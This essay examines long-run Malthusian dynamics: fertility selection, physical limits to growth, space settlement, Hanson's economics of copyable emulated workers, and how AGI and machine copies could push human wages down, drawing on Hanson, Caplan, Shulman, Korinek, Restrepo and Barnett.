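It isn't clear whether the link between parents' and children's family sizes is getting stronger. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* reports that it has weakened in France. After allowing for social background, it was half as strong among women of the 1960s generation as among those born about forty years earlier. Most earlier studies of rich countries had found it stable or rising. The economist Tom Vogl finds that the link strengthens as fertility approaches replacement level, which counteracts further decline. According to Arenberg and colleagues,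 though, his results imply that the effect on overall fertility has been small so far.

Selection also requires some group to keep its fertility above replacement, and fertility is falling almost everywhere. Arenberg and colleagues find that in 46 of 48 mostly poorer countries, which together account for about 60% of the world's births, younger generations of women are having fewer children by age 30 than older ones did. The same is true of all sixteen groups they distinguish in India by region, religion, schooling and urban or rural residence. In the United States, religious women have more children than other women, but completed family size fell by about 20% in both groups between the generations born in the 1940s and the 1970s. The share of Americans who report being religious also fell, from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019.

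Defenders of the selection argument can reply that a cultural shift toward small families may lower fertility only temporarily. Colleran's *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (2016) describes a model by Martin Kolk and colleagues in which people inherit a preference for large or small families but can copy their way of life from others. A new small-family lifestyle spreads quickly among those open to it. The people who resist it have more children, and their descendants eventually make up most of the population. Low fertility lasts only if new small-family lifestyles keep appearing fast enough to attract the descendants of those who resisted the last one.

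The past two centuries may have been such a run of new lifestyles, with contraception, longer schooling and paid work for women arriving one after another. Collins and Page suspect that the run could end, since people in rich countries already have nearly complete control over births. Hanson has become less sure that selection will reverse the decline. In a later Overcoming Bias post, *How Long Will Population Fall?*, he finds it suspicious that it would do so now, when it had no such visible effect during centuries of decline in the Greek and Roman empires. He still thinks a reversal is possible, but expects that if one group replaced everyone else, its culture would also drift.

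On this evidence, selection is unlikely to restore population growth within the next few generations, and the decline could last for centuries. Growth seems more likely to return over tens of thousands of years, because preventing it would require fertility to stay low in every group. A single group could restore growth if it kept its birth rate high and its children remained members, and Arenberg and colleagues allow that such a group may yet arise.

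Prosperity itself could also bring back large families. In Yango's model, people have slightly more children when AI raises their household income, but they save more and have fewer children when they live longer. No one has observed the AI effect, but it would be a step back towards the old link between income and births.

### How long can productivity keep growing?

If selection works slowly, the outcome depends on whether productivity is still growing when selection has finished. Even growth of 1% a year, which is slow by modern standards, would multiply productivity by more than 10^129 over 30,000 years, about a tenth of the time our species has existed.

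Hanson estimates that our galaxy has about 10^70 atoms, so with no change in population, each atom would then have to support 10^59 economies the size of today's. Even an income that doubled only once a century would grow by a factor of 10^3000 over a million years. In *Limits To Growth*, also on Overcoming Bias, Hanson concludes that economic growth must fall below feasible population growth within the next million years.

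Particular inputs run out much sooner. The world uses about 2 × 10^13 watts of power, and the Sun gives off about 4 × 10^26. At 1% growth a year, energy use would equal the Sun's whole output after about 3,100 years. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* discusses similar limits on computing. Physicists have calculated how long computers could keep improving in theory, but they did so by assuming conditions such as expansion at the speed of light, so the practical limit probably comes a good deal earlier.

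Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, objected on Econlib (2009) that "Economics is about value, not matter." He argued that people pay for experiences, and that a convincing virtual world could give everyone an empire without using many more atoms. In his follow-up, *Robin's Atoms* (2009), he imagines a universe with only one person, who lives as a god in a superb virtual reality machine. On this view, growth could go on forever in simulations.

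In *Limits To Growth*, Hanson doubts that a virtual empire could be worth 10^3000 times an ordinary life. If it were, a sensible person would give up a large, certain improvement for a tiny chance of the empire, and nobody seems to want anything that much. Games and films already provide a good part of what virtual reality offers, and better graphics won't supply the rest.

This argument is persuasive about creatures like us, but it rests on psychology, and physics doesn't settle the matter. *This Can Go On pt 2* warns that our intuitions about how much value an atom can support are unreliable. A single hydrogen atom can in theory store 4 million bits of information, which is far more than most people would guess but still very little for running 10^59 world economies. Holden Karnofsky concedes on his blog, Cold Takes, that the argument from atoms was never a proof that growth of 2% a year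 is impossible. He guesses that a civilisation which understood what it valued, and how to arrange matter to get it, would come close to the limit quickly rather than over thousands of years.

The dispute matters less for the trap than it seems to, because a limit on the number of people holds a Malthusian population in check, and people need food, space and energy however good their entertainment is. Ten billion people increasing by 1% a year would outnumber the atoms in the galaxy after about 14,000 years. Even if Caplan is right that value can grow without limit, such a population would still reach a physical limit. His objection bears on what life at that limit would be like.

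### Settling space

Space has a great deal of unused land, and it might seem that people could stay ahead of the trap by spreading out. Suppose that settlers move outwards in every direction at a constant speed. The volume they occupy grows as the cube of time, t³, and its growth rate is

3t² / t³ = 3/t

Resources grow by 0.3% a year after 1,000 years, and by 0.0003% a year after a million. A population growing by 0.1% a year therefore grows faster than its resources from year 3,000 onwards. These figures are generous, because our galaxy is a thin disc. Once settlers had filled its thickness, they could spread only sideways, and the growth rate would fall from 3/t to 2/t, where t is the time in years.

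Between year 1,000 and year 1,000,000, the settled volume increases a billionfold. This leaves room for the population to double thirty times, which would take 3,000 years if it doubled every century. Ships ten times as fast would reach a thousand times the volume, but that allows only about ten more doublings, and the volume would still grow at a rate of 3/t in year t.

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, argues that even the settlers at the very edge, who always have empty land ahead of them, might not be rich. In his model, colonists land at an "oasis", such as a star, build up resources there and then launch "seeds" towards other oases. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so whoever arrives first gets it. Colonies differ in what they want, and the process runs for long enough that the fastest lineages lead.

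Let N be the number of seeds that a colony launches and M the number it must launch, on average, for one to survive the journey. Each colony at the front then founds N/M new ones. If N/M is more than one, some colonies could leave a little sooner or fly a little faster, accept higher losses, and still keep up their numbers while pulling ahead. Their descendants would become the new front. The process stops only when N/M equals one, and growth at each oasis just makes up for deaths on the way.

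The leading colonists may have a whole star system to themselves and still have nothing to spare, because competition, rather than crowding, makes them put everything into seeds for new colonies. Those who kept something back for comfort would fall behind, though they might live well enough. The regions the wave has passed through could be largely empty and full of unused resources, since most stragglers would be in a hurry to catch up. This doesn't quite fit the idea of a crowded far future, and it shows that selection for speed can produce a different world from selection for numbers.

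The result depends on many short hops, which give selection many generations to act. *Space races*, from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considers long-range settlement instead. A civilisation that launched directly to distant targets would use few resources and go through few generations, so competition within it might lead to other strategies. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson says the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate their behaviour during a crucial period, and that without coordination, selection would determine it.

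### A "dream time"?

In *This is the Dream Time*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson uses slow growth and renewed fertility to argue that the present is a short period in which income grows faster than population. Our distant ancestors lived near subsistence in a fragmented world where little changed, and he expects our distant descendants to do the same, with far more knowledge. The title comes from Aboriginal Australian stories about the age in which the world took shape.

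He thinks this period is distinctive because false beliefs and badly adapted values shape people's lives so much. Our ancestors had illusions too, but these rarely made them much worse off, because their behaviour suited the world they lived in. Our behaviour suits our fast-changing world less well, so our illusions hurt us more, though we are rich enough that people can still live long and happily. One of his examples is that people in rich countries could afford many surviving children but choose to have few. He argues that groups that have more children will eventually outgrow the economy, unless "strong central controls" prevent it. Fifteen years later, in *Dreamtime Drift*, he wrote that he had given too little thought to how behaviour would change within the dream time, and to how painful the return of selection might be.

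Some parts of this claim are more certain than others. Growth in material output will almost certainly have to slow. It is plausible, for the reasons above, that some group will keep up high fertility for thousands of years, but this is far from established. The lack of central control is an assumption.

Limits to growth don't create a trap on their own. If productivity and population both stop growing, income stays where it is. In 2009, Hanson put the median person's income worldwide at roughly five times subsistence. If productivity stayed at that level permanently and a = 0.5, the population would have to grow 25-fold to bring income down to subsistence, which would take about 320 years at 1% a year. If the population shrank instead, income would rise.

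Restraint on births has to be almost exact and last for a very long time. Over 10,000 years, growth of 0.1% a year multiplies a population about 22,000 times, while a decline of 0.1% a year would reduce ten billion people to fewer than half a million. No population stays close to a constant size for that long by luck, so something has to push births up when people are scarce and down when they are numerous. In the Malthusian model, poverty does this. Expensive housing, a custom of late marriage or a deliberate policy could do it while people were still comfortable.

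Such a population would have a high subsistence income, in the first section's sense. Families who kept having children when others felt they couldn't afford them would become more common, and this selection would gradually lower the income at which population growth stopped. In *Future Fertility*, Hanson argues that the only floor is the point at which people can't feed another child.

No one knows how fast the drift would be. Farm labourers in England in 1650 still earned several times what they needed to stay alive and fit for work, even though selection could have lowered that income over thousands of years of farming. Disease helped keep incomes up, but so did late marriage, a custom that evidently survived even though couples who married young could have had more children.

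## What changes when workers can be copied?

Slow reproduction and small families may keep biological humans out of the Malthusian trap for thousands of years, but workers that run on computers wouldn't have this protection. A copy could start work the day it was made, and even if only a few people wanted copies, they could make enough to fill every job in a trade.

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) worked out the economics of emulations, which he then called uploads. He assumed that researchers would learn to model a particular brain, piece by piece, before they could write software as capable as a human. Since an emulation would have the skills of the person it came from, employers would pay for its work.

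### The contract lawyer

Hanson imagines an emulation who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't care whether there are more lawyers like her. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, spouse and possessions, and the copy would start without them. Hanson thinks the lawyer might well agree if she expects the copy to find its life worth living, which depends on whether its wages, plus any savings it starts with, cover some minimum standard of living.

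A human child needs about two decades of care and schooling before it can practise law. A lawyer's copy of herself needs neither, because it remembers everything she knew when she made it. Its main cost is the computer it runs on. If wages are high enough, the copy can borrow the money for the computer and repay it from its earnings, so the lawyer doesn't have to be rich to have many copies.

An emulated lawyer who is willing to be copied will keep agreeing to copies until a lawyer's expected income falls to the lowest level she finds acceptable. Most other emulations might refuse to copy themselves for so little, but a few willing lawyers can supply any number of copies, and the wage depends on how many lawyers there are. Hanson's only condition is that there are too many of these willing lawyers to conspire to keep wages up. The wage should then fall to nearly the lowest that any one of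 them will accept. Many other lawyers lose their work even though there are more lawyers than ever, a large share of them copies of one person.

People willing to be copied are probably not hard to find. A comment in *Superintelligence 18*, a LessWrong forum discussion, suggests that some people alive today, such as egoists who don't identify with their copies, would agree to it with hardly any assurances about what happened to the copy.

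Trades in which no emulation is trained would follow more slowly. Lenders can finance copies to learn a job if its wage is far enough above an emulation's minimum to repay the cost of training.

### How far copying goes

Suppose a lawyer earns 100 a year and a copy's upkeep is 10 a year, including the interest on its loan. Suppose also that the wage is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of lawyers, as in the first section's economy with a = 0.5. Each new copy then earns more than its upkeep until there are 100 times as many lawyers and the wage has fallen to 10. If the number of lawyers doubles every year, this takes less than seven years.

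| Years | Lawyers for each original one | Wage | Wage minus upkeep | Wages of all these lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 4 | 50 | 40 | 200 |
| 4 | 16 | 25 | 15 | 400 |
| 6 | 64 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 800 |
| 6.6 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 1,000 |

Lawyers as a group end up earning ten times as much as before, while each of them earns a tenth as much.

A human population that doubled every 25 years, the rate Malthus thought possible, would take about 166 years to grow a hundredfold. To keep lawyers' wages constant while the number of lawyers doubled every year, productivity would have to rise by 41% a year. In early nineteenth-century England, it rose by about 5% a decade.

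If only one lawyer in a thousand were willing to make copies, and her copies doubled every year, the wage would still reach 10 after about 17 years, ten years later than if every lawyer were willing. By then 99% of all lawyers would be her copies.

Copying can also stop before incomes fall to subsistence. If even the most willing lawyer insists on an income of 20, copying stops at 25 lawyers for each original one. Hanson calls this a values limit. He contrasts it with a subsistence limit, at which a copy living on any less would work so much worse that it couldn't earn enough to cover even that lower standard of living. He expected values limits not to last, because lenders would seek out capable people who were content with very little.

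Wages still fall to the level of upkeep when computers get cheaper. In a mailing-list reply, *Re: overpopulation - more*, Hanson (1998) argued that the size and cost of the hardware affect the number of emulations but not the prediction of subsistence wages. If upkeep in the example were 1 instead of 10, there would be 10,000 lawyers for each original one, and each would earn 1.

### The Age of Em

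*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) extended the argument to a whole society of emulations, or "ems". Hanson estimates that almost all wages would fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of renting an em's hardware and utilities once 1,000 scanned humans were competing for jobs and engineers had found 1,000 useful ways to adjust their minds. The copies of one human form a "clan", and the thousand most productive clans earn most of the wages.

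In *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans*, an io9 interview from before the book came out, Hanson split the wage for a job into three parts: the cost of renting and running the hardware, the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, and whatever extra it takes to get two good ems to compete for the job. Mass copying makes the training part very small. If training a lawyer costs 1,000, ten copies must each earn back 100 over their careers, but 10,000 copies need to earn back only 0.1 each.

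Most of the extra pay for talent disappears as well. Lawyers now earn more than janitors partly because fewer people can do legal work, but anyone who can copy one lawyer can have as many as they like. In a passage Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson concludes that ems would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than we do.

In the io9 interview, Hanson also points out that a copy who works for eight hours and then ends uses a third as much hardware per hour of work as one who also rests for sixteen. He therefore expects most em workers to be short-lived copies. In the lawyer example, using such copies would reduce upkeep from 10 to 3.3 and raise the final number of lawyers from 100 to 900.

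The book leaves some doubt about how close wages would be to subsistence. In the review *The Age of Em* (2016), Bayesian Investor asks whether they would be 1% or 50% above it, and thinks the difference is important. In a reply below the review, a commenter, apparently Hanson, guesses that 10% would be typical.

### A boom with falling wages

*The Age of Em* suggests in its introduction that, despite these wages, the em economy might double every month or so, more because the number of ems grows than because of innovation. Today, factories can produce machines quickly, but the workers who use them take decades to grow up. In an em economy, factories can produce workers quickly too.

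A formal model by Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, gives more cautious numbers. The growth rate of total output is

(t + hn + mc) / (1 − k − m)

where t is the growth rate of general technology, n is human population growth and c is the rate at which computer prices fall. The letters h, m and k are the weights of human labour, computers and all other capital in production.

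Hanson sets t at 1% and n at 1.5%, and assumes that computer prices halve every two years, so c is about 35%. While computers can do few jobs, h is 0.25, m is 0.02 and k is 0.5, and output grows by 4.3% a year. Once machines can replace human workers, the weight of labour moves to computers, so h falls to 0 and m rises to 0.27. Growth then rises to 45% a year, and output doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. Growth speeds up because falling computer prices now make labour cheaper to produce.

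At these rates, output in the machine economy grows about 2.5-fold in two years, while the number of machine workers grows almost fivefold. Output per worker therefore halves, and so does the wage. The rent on a machine's hardware also halves, so the machine can still cover its costs but never builds up a surplus.

Hanson assumes that factories can build machines instantly and that nothing wears out, so the exact speeds are only illustrative. The fall in output per worker depends on diminishing returns. The weights on workers, computers and other capital add up to 0.77, so doubling all three less than doubles output. Hanson doesn't name a fixed factor, but something like one must be limiting output.

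### Machines with owners

An AI system owned by a company receives no wage and may have no desire for copies of itself. But the company may want more copies as long as each additional one earns more than it costs to run. This is the lawyer's calculation, except that the company both makes the decision and pays for the copies.

Hanson's growth model covers this case because it requires only that whoever pays for a new machine recovers the money from the machine's earnings. He notes that this can happen whether machines repay their own debts or people own them outright. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he considers robots that are illegal, enslaved, in debt, or free but subject to eviction for unpaid rent. He finds that his main conclusions hardly depend on which of these is most common. In each case, the number of machines grows faster than the economy, so wealth per machine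 falls while total wealth rises.

While the wage is above upkeep, the difference goes to whoever owns the copy. In the first year of the lawyer example, an owner would collect 90 from each copy. By the end, the wage would have fallen to upkeep and the owner would collect nothing, which is why Hanson told io9 that slavery offers little profit when wages are near subsistence. Before then, the profits are very large and are the reason for making more copies.

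Ownership also removes the values limit. Some emulations might refuse to make copies that would earn less than 20, but the owner of an AI system can keep adding copies until the wage falls to 10, regardless of what the system would accept. The trap's first condition, that the number of workers grows whenever a worker produces more than its upkeep, could therefore hold more reliably for owned AI than for emulations.

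Much of *The Age of Em* doesn't apply to AI, because Hanson's predictions about clans, leisure and careers rely on ems having human minds. Even the number of AI workers may not be very informative, since one system running twice as fast can do the work of two. The argument still predicts the price of a given amount of work, but it doesn't settle whether a poor AI system is worse off in any way that matters.

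AI companies already run many copies of the same trained model at once, so they can copy workers of a kind at scale. This doesn't show a Malthusian equilibrium, in which one more copy would earn only its upkeep, so nobody would gain by buying another chip to run it on. Current AI systems also can't replace human workers in every task.

### Families that restrict copying

Copies of the same lawyer might agree to limit their numbers. Hanson suggested in 1994 that some families of copies would decide centrally how many copies to make, so that they could charge enough to recover the cost of training.

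In the lawyer example, a family that supplied every lawyer would have the most left over with 25 lawyers for each original one. The wage would then be 20, twice the upkeep, and the family would have 250 left after upkeep. With 100 lawyers it would have nothing left, because each additional copy lowers the wage of all the others.

Such a family has to stop its own members from undercutting it. In a discussion on Overcoming Bias, a critic argues that a copy who must choose between a low wage and deletion will take the low wage. One defector is enough, since employers can fill every job with copies of it. Hanson replies that the family pays for training and marketing in return for a share of wages. He says that a copy bound by this contract can't accept a job that pays bare subsistence, and that families without such contracts go bankrupt. The critic asks what could deter a copy who has nothing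 to lose, and Hanson doesn't really explain how anyone would enforce the contract.

Limits on copying might not need enforcement if the copies are loyal to their group. Shulman (2010) argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that evolutionary pressures would favour groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. A company that owns an AI system and can prevent its theft hardly faces the enforcement problem, because it can decline to run more copies.

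Competition from other families is harder to avoid. Suppose the next-best family needs 10% more hardware for the same work, so its upkeep is 11. If the leading family charges more than 11, its rival can profitably take the job. The leading family must therefore supply about 83 lawyers rather than 25, and its wage is only 10% above upkeep. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson reaches a similar margin by assuming that ems' incomes would differ in the same ratio as some present-day fortunes. He calculates that the best workers could take about six extra minutes of leisure per hour.

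Differences in skill thus protect wages only if the best worker is well ahead of the second best. Nobody would copy the median worker if the second best were available, which answers one commenter's objection that the best worker in a very difficult job can be many times as productive as the median one. The need for variety may protect some jobs better. Hanson grants that a large family of similar minds could do badly in creative trades. Employers in those trades would presumably hire from several families, but each family could still make more copies.

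If a company owns the AI, restricting the supply of copies would help the company and not the copies. If one company were far ahead of its competitors, the price of a lawyer's work might stay at 20, but the company would keep the extra 10.

### Caplan's objections

In a post on Econlib, Bryan Caplan almost completely agrees with Hanson's central prediction that intelligent machines will vastly outnumber humans and earn only subsistence wages. He disagrees about who the machines would be and how fast their economy would grow.

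In the Bet On It post *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan asks why employers wouldn't copy the most robot-like people, humble workaholics with little personal life who never complain. Hanson bases his predictions of em behavior largely on human behavior, so if almost all ems came from such unusual people, most of the book's details would be wrong. In a later Bet On It post, Caplan adds that the humans who made the first copies would choose both which brains to copy and the circumstances in which the copies woke up. He expects a large majority of ems to be effectively slaves.

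In *Caplan on Age of Em*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson answers that working habits have always varied widely. Men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and we can still understand them by analogy with ourselves. He also thinks the best model for ems is the few hundred most productive people in the world, who don't work well under threats.

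The dispute affects what an em society would be like much more than it affects wages. Docile workers who ask for nothing would, if anything, bring wages closer to the cost of upkeep, and Caplan's version of the em economy is nearly the same as an economy of owned AI. A reader commenting on Econlib (2016) goes further and doubts that anyone would use ems at all, since nobody would emulate the world's best taxi driver to steer an autonomous car. If ordinary software is cheaper, the argument about copying applies to that software.

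Caplan's other main objection is to Hanson's forecast that the economy would double every month. One reason Hanson gives for this rate is that a 3D printer can already print about half its own parts in three days. Caplan replies in Bet On It that hundreds of bottlenecks, such as zoning rules and scarce natural resources, would slow growth, and that he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's present growth rate. Hanson responds that people could have raised the same doubts before farming or industry, and that a city or nation that removed the obstacles might quickly dominate the rest.

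Caplan may well be right about the speed, but wages can fall without such a boom. With a = 0.5 and productivity growing by 2% a year, they fall whenever the number of workers grows by more than 4% a year. If the number of copies grew by 10% a year, the wage in the example would take about 77 years to fall from 100 to 10. Bottlenecks could give people several decades to respond, but they would prevent the fall only if they held the growth in copies to 4% a year or less.

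### Chips and power

Early on, the supply of computers would limit copying more than willingness to make copies would. In *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, an interview with Rob Wiblin, Shulman says an H100, an AI chip costing tens of thousands of dollars, performs roughly as much computation as a human brain. If manufacturers added 10 million of them to a world of 8 billion people each year, the total would grow by only about 0.1% annually.

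A shortage of chips limits the number of copies, but it doesn't make them richer. Suppose there are only enough chips for 25 lawyers per original one, so the wage is 20. A copy could live on 10 if chips rented at cost. But many more copies would like to run, and they will bid up the rent until upkeep is also 20. The chip owners then receive the extra 10 per copy. The critic on Overcoming Bias describes this as an auction in which the copies bid everything they earn for computing time. Rising upkeep can therefore leave copies with no surplus, as falling wages can.

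Manufacturers can build more chips, but the amount of energy people can use without overheating the Earth is closer to a true fixed factor. Shulman estimates that collecting 5–10% of the sunlight that reaches the planet would provide about a million watts per person. A human brain runs on 20 watts, so if computers became as efficient as brains, this would power 50,000 brain-equivalents of AI per person. He values their work at more than $50 billion per person at today's prices.

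If so many copies were working, the price of skilled work would fall. If it fell with the square root of the quantity of work, a 50,000-fold increase in quantity would reduce the price about 220-fold. The work would still be worth a little over $200 million per person.

The square root is only an assumption. Shulman reports that in the past, each doubling of computing raised the computer industry's revenue by about a fifth of a doubling, or about 15%. The price of a unit of computing therefore fell by about 43%, compared with 29% under the square-root rule. He thinks revenue rose so little because computers could do only a small part of the economy's work, so more computing didn't help much while everything else stayed the same. As AI takes on more tasks, he expects revenue to rise in proportion to computing or faster, in which case the price of a copy's work would not fall as copies multiplied.

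But that can continue only while every other input grows too. Suppose the fixed factor matters little, with a = 0.1. The wage would then fall to 10 only after the number of workers had grown 10-billion-fold, and the Earth's energy would run out long before that. If it ran out when there were 50,000 workers for each original one, the wage would still be 34. Copies would then compete for power until their upkeep rose from 10 to 34, and the owners of the energy supply would collect the difference as rent.

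Yearly doubling would bring the number of workers to that point in about 16 years. The rest of the solar system has roughly 2 billion times as much energy and capacity to shed heat, according to Shulman. If the copies could build fast enough to keep doubling every year, they would use that up in another 31 years.

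## What would happen to human wages?

A human lawyer sells the same service as the copies, so her wage also falls as they multiply. But in the lawyer example, only the number of lawyers grew. If everything else workers need grew just as fast, each extra machine worker would add as much output as the one before, and the wage wouldn't have to fall.

### When capital keeps pace

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, study an economy in which machines can do anything a person can. Total labour is the number of human workers, H, plus the number of machine workers, M. With capital K, output is

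Y = F(K, H + M)

and doubling both capital and labour doubles it. Suppose capital and labour matter equally, so that Y = 200 × √(K × (H + M)), and that 100 people start with 100 units of capital.

| | Capital | Human and machine workers | Output | Wage | Human wages as a share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before machine workers | 100 | 100 | 20,000 | 100 | 50% |
| 300 machine workers arrive | 100 | 400 | 40,000 | 50 | 12.5% |
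| Capital catches up | 400 | 400 | 80,000 | 100 | 12.5% |
| Both keep growing | 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,000,000 | 100 | 0.5% |

The first machine workers halve the wage and double the income of capital owners, from 10,000 to 20,000. That higher return gives people a reason to invest, and once capital has also quadrupled, the wage is back at 100. From then on the economy can grow without limit while human wages stay the same and shrink towards zero as a share of output. Korinek and Stiglitz think this would not be too bad for workers, provided they don't care how their income compares with other people's.

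Korinek and Stiglitz cite research suggesting that capital may need decades to adjust to a major labour-saving technology. But if investors anticipate the technology and invest early, wages could rise before they fall.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more optimistic about average wages. He assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human workers in every task, and computing power that grows without limit. In his model, a person's wage can't exceed the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. People may keep doing some work, perhaps in hospitality or the arts, because the economy can grow without more of it and automating it isn't worth the cost. But the same limit on wages applies there, since employers would automate the work if people charged more.

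Labour's share of income would still fall almost to zero, even if each worker earned more than today. Restrepo cites an estimate that computers could eventually perform 10^54 operations a second. At the top of his range of estimates, ten billion human brains would together perform 10^28. Workers would then earn about one part in 10^26 of all income.

To show that average wages don't fall, Restrepo imagines that a representative group of workers moves to a zone without AGI and works as people did before, producing as much per head as they used to. If that were more than they earn outside the zone, the move would raise total output, and in a competitive economy it would already have happened. Average wages must therefore be at least as high as before AGI. The argument fails, as Restrepo acknowledges, if the zone needs a finite resource such as land or energy, because the workers there would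 have to outbid the AGI economy for it. He expects AGI to help expand the supply of both, which would reduce the problem but not remove it.

### When something is fixed

Korinek and Stiglitz find that human wages fall if production needs a factor that nobody can make more of, such as land, and that the owners of this factor receive all the gains. If land accounts for a fifth of output, and labour and capital for two fifths each, the wage falls by about 13% each time labour and capital both double on the same land. Once both have grown 100,000-fold, the wage is a tenth of what it was and total rent is 10,000 times as high.

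Land can also make workers poorer as consumers, because they would need somewhere to live even if production needed no land. Korinek and Stiglitz describe a city in which rich owners take the best places near the centre, and workers, whose wages have not changed, move to the edge and spend more time commuting.

### The wage in the long run

How far wages fall depends on when people stop adding machines. Let h be the amount of work a person does in a year, m the amount a machine does, and p the price of a unit of work. If employers don't care who does the work, a person earns p × h and a machine earns p × m. Owners keep adding machines while each one earns more than its upkeep, u, so p falls until p × m = u. The human wage is then

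w = u × h/m

or machine upkeep times human output divided by machine output. If a machine does ten people's work and its upkeep is the same as one person's, the human wage is a tenth of subsistence.

The human wage depends on what machines cost per unit of work, so a very capable machine can still leave people with a good wage if it is expensive to run. If a machine did the work of ten people but cost as much to maintain as twenty, the human wage would be twice subsistence. But machines have some large advantages, such as longer working hours. A machine that matched a person in skill, speed and yearly upkeep, but worked 168 hours a week instead of 40, would do 4.2 times as much work, and the human wage would be about 24% of subsistence.

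The formula doesn't include land or the general level of technology. We can see why in the first section's economy, which has 100 units of land, productivity of 20 and a = 0.5. Landowners keep the rent, and 100 workers earn the subsistence wage of 10. We then add machines that each do the work of ten people for an upkeep of 10.

| | Machines | Total output | Rent | Human wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
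| No machines | 0 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Machines multiply | 990 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| Land then doubles | 1,990 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 1 |
| Or productivity doubles | 3,990 | 80,000 | 40,000 | 1 |

Extra land or better technology raises what a machine can earn, so owners add machines until the next one again earns only 10. Doubling the land leads them to add 1,000 machines, and doubling productivity leads them to add 3,000. The human wage changes only if machine upkeep changes or if people become more or less productive relative to machines. A new chip that halved machine upkeep would therefore halve the human wage.

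In a trap with only human workers, wages that fall below subsistence recover as the population shrinks. Matthew Barnett points out in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) that AGI removes this floor. In the example, if all 100 people stopped working, ten more machines would take their place and the wage would still be 1. Barnett expects machines to need less energy than people for the same work, even if their hardware is no more efficient than a brain, because people get tired and didn't evolve for modern jobs. Machines could also make food more expensive by competing for farmland.

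Wages this low might look like mass unemployment because, as Korinek and Stiglitz note, people can't survive on a job that pays less than their cost of living unless they have other support. The population could fall without starvation if more and more people decided that they couldn't afford children, given the price of space and education.

### How wages could rise first

Barnett divides the future into two periods. While technology is far from its physical limits, more AGI means more research, and productivity may grow fast enough to keep wages rising. Near those limits, innovation nearly stops, the number of machines keeps growing, and the scarcity of land and energy pushes wages down.

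Wages could also crash early if AI systems multiply much faster than the roads, factories and other capital they work with. Barnett notes that the world's computing power doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American rail network would take enormous planning. His personal guess is that there is a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below subsistence, the bare minimum for survival, within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. He has allowed for regulation and for customers who prefer human workers. He is broadly optimistic about human welfare because wages aren't the only possible source of income.

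In Hanson's model, the same machines raise wages at first and lower them later. Every job makes the others more valuable, so a computer that does the accounts well makes a human manager more productive. Computers take over the jobs in which people have the smallest advantage, and while many jobs remain for people, wages rise with the economy. Once few remain, wages fall nearly as fast as computer prices, which halve every two years in his example.

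Computers could take over many jobs quickly. If people's advantage over computers is three times as large in a job at the 75th percentile as in one at the 25th, and output per person grows by 22% a year, computers would go from doing a quarter of all jobs to doing three quarters in four years. Wages could keep rising only if there were always some jobs in which the human advantage was even larger.

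Horses went through a similar reversal. Carriages and ploughs made them more useful, and then cars and tractors replaced them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this comparison in *Superintelligence* (2014), reporting that the United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and 2 million in the early 1950s. In terms of the formula, a tractor did so much work for its upkeep that a horse's work was no longer worth its feed. Even if machines have raised the value of a kind of labour for a long time, they may not keep doing so. The comparison is a weaker guide to what would happen to people, because they can own things and vote.

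*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) describes a race between automation and investment. It divides work into small tasks, ranked by how much computation a machine needs to do each one. As computers improve, machines can take over harder tasks, which pushes workers into the tasks that remain. Meanwhile, people accumulate capital, which makes the remaining human work more valuable.

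With Korinek and Suh's parameters, if machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, wages grow by about 2% a year, roughly as they have in rich countries. Wages grow faster as automation speeds up, until the automation rate reaches 9% a year and wages grow by 18% a year. Beyond that rate, investment can't keep up with automation and wage growth slows. Wages stop growing when the automation rate reaches 18%, and at any higher rate they collapse to the point where an additional worker is worth no more than an additional unit of capital. With their starting values, this wage is almost two thirds below the initial one.

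In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages can collapse before machines can do everything. If full automation takes 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse some time before it is complete. If it takes five years, they collapse after about three. Wages also collapse when a burst of automation leaves many hard tasks to people, but they start to recover around year nine, once enough capital has accumulated to make labour scarce again.

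Adding a fixed factor makes the outlook for wages worse. If that factor accounts for 10% of output, wages peak after about ten years even when automation proceeds at its historical pace. This timing means little because this version of the model leaves out general technical progress. The long-run level is more informative: wages settle at the interest and depreciation on one unit of capital. This matches the formula above when one unit of capital does one person's work and its upkeep consists of those two costs.

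### Does comparative advantage protect wages?

Many economists reply that people will always have something to sell, because of comparative advantage. Even if machines are better at everything, people can still gain by doing the work where their disadvantage is smallest.

Suppose that in one day a machine can draft 100 contracts or clean 10 rooms, while a person can draft one contract or clean one room. The machine gives up 10 contracts for every room it cleans, while the person gives up only one. People should therefore clean rooms and leave contracts to the machines. But if a day of machine time costs $10, a machine can clean a room for $1. Nobody will pay a person more than that, so a person can earn at most $1 a day. This is ten times what the person could earn from contracts, but far too little to live on if a day's food costs $10.

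Comparative advantage therefore implies that people can find work, but not that they can live on the pay, an objection Barnett also makes. It also doesn't guarantee that any kind of work will be done only by people. Restrepo points out that if only people did an essential job, output of everything else would grow while that job held the economy back, and using machines there too would become profitable. Similarly, in Ricardo's theory of trade, a very large country can produce both goods and set their relative price, while its small partner specialises.

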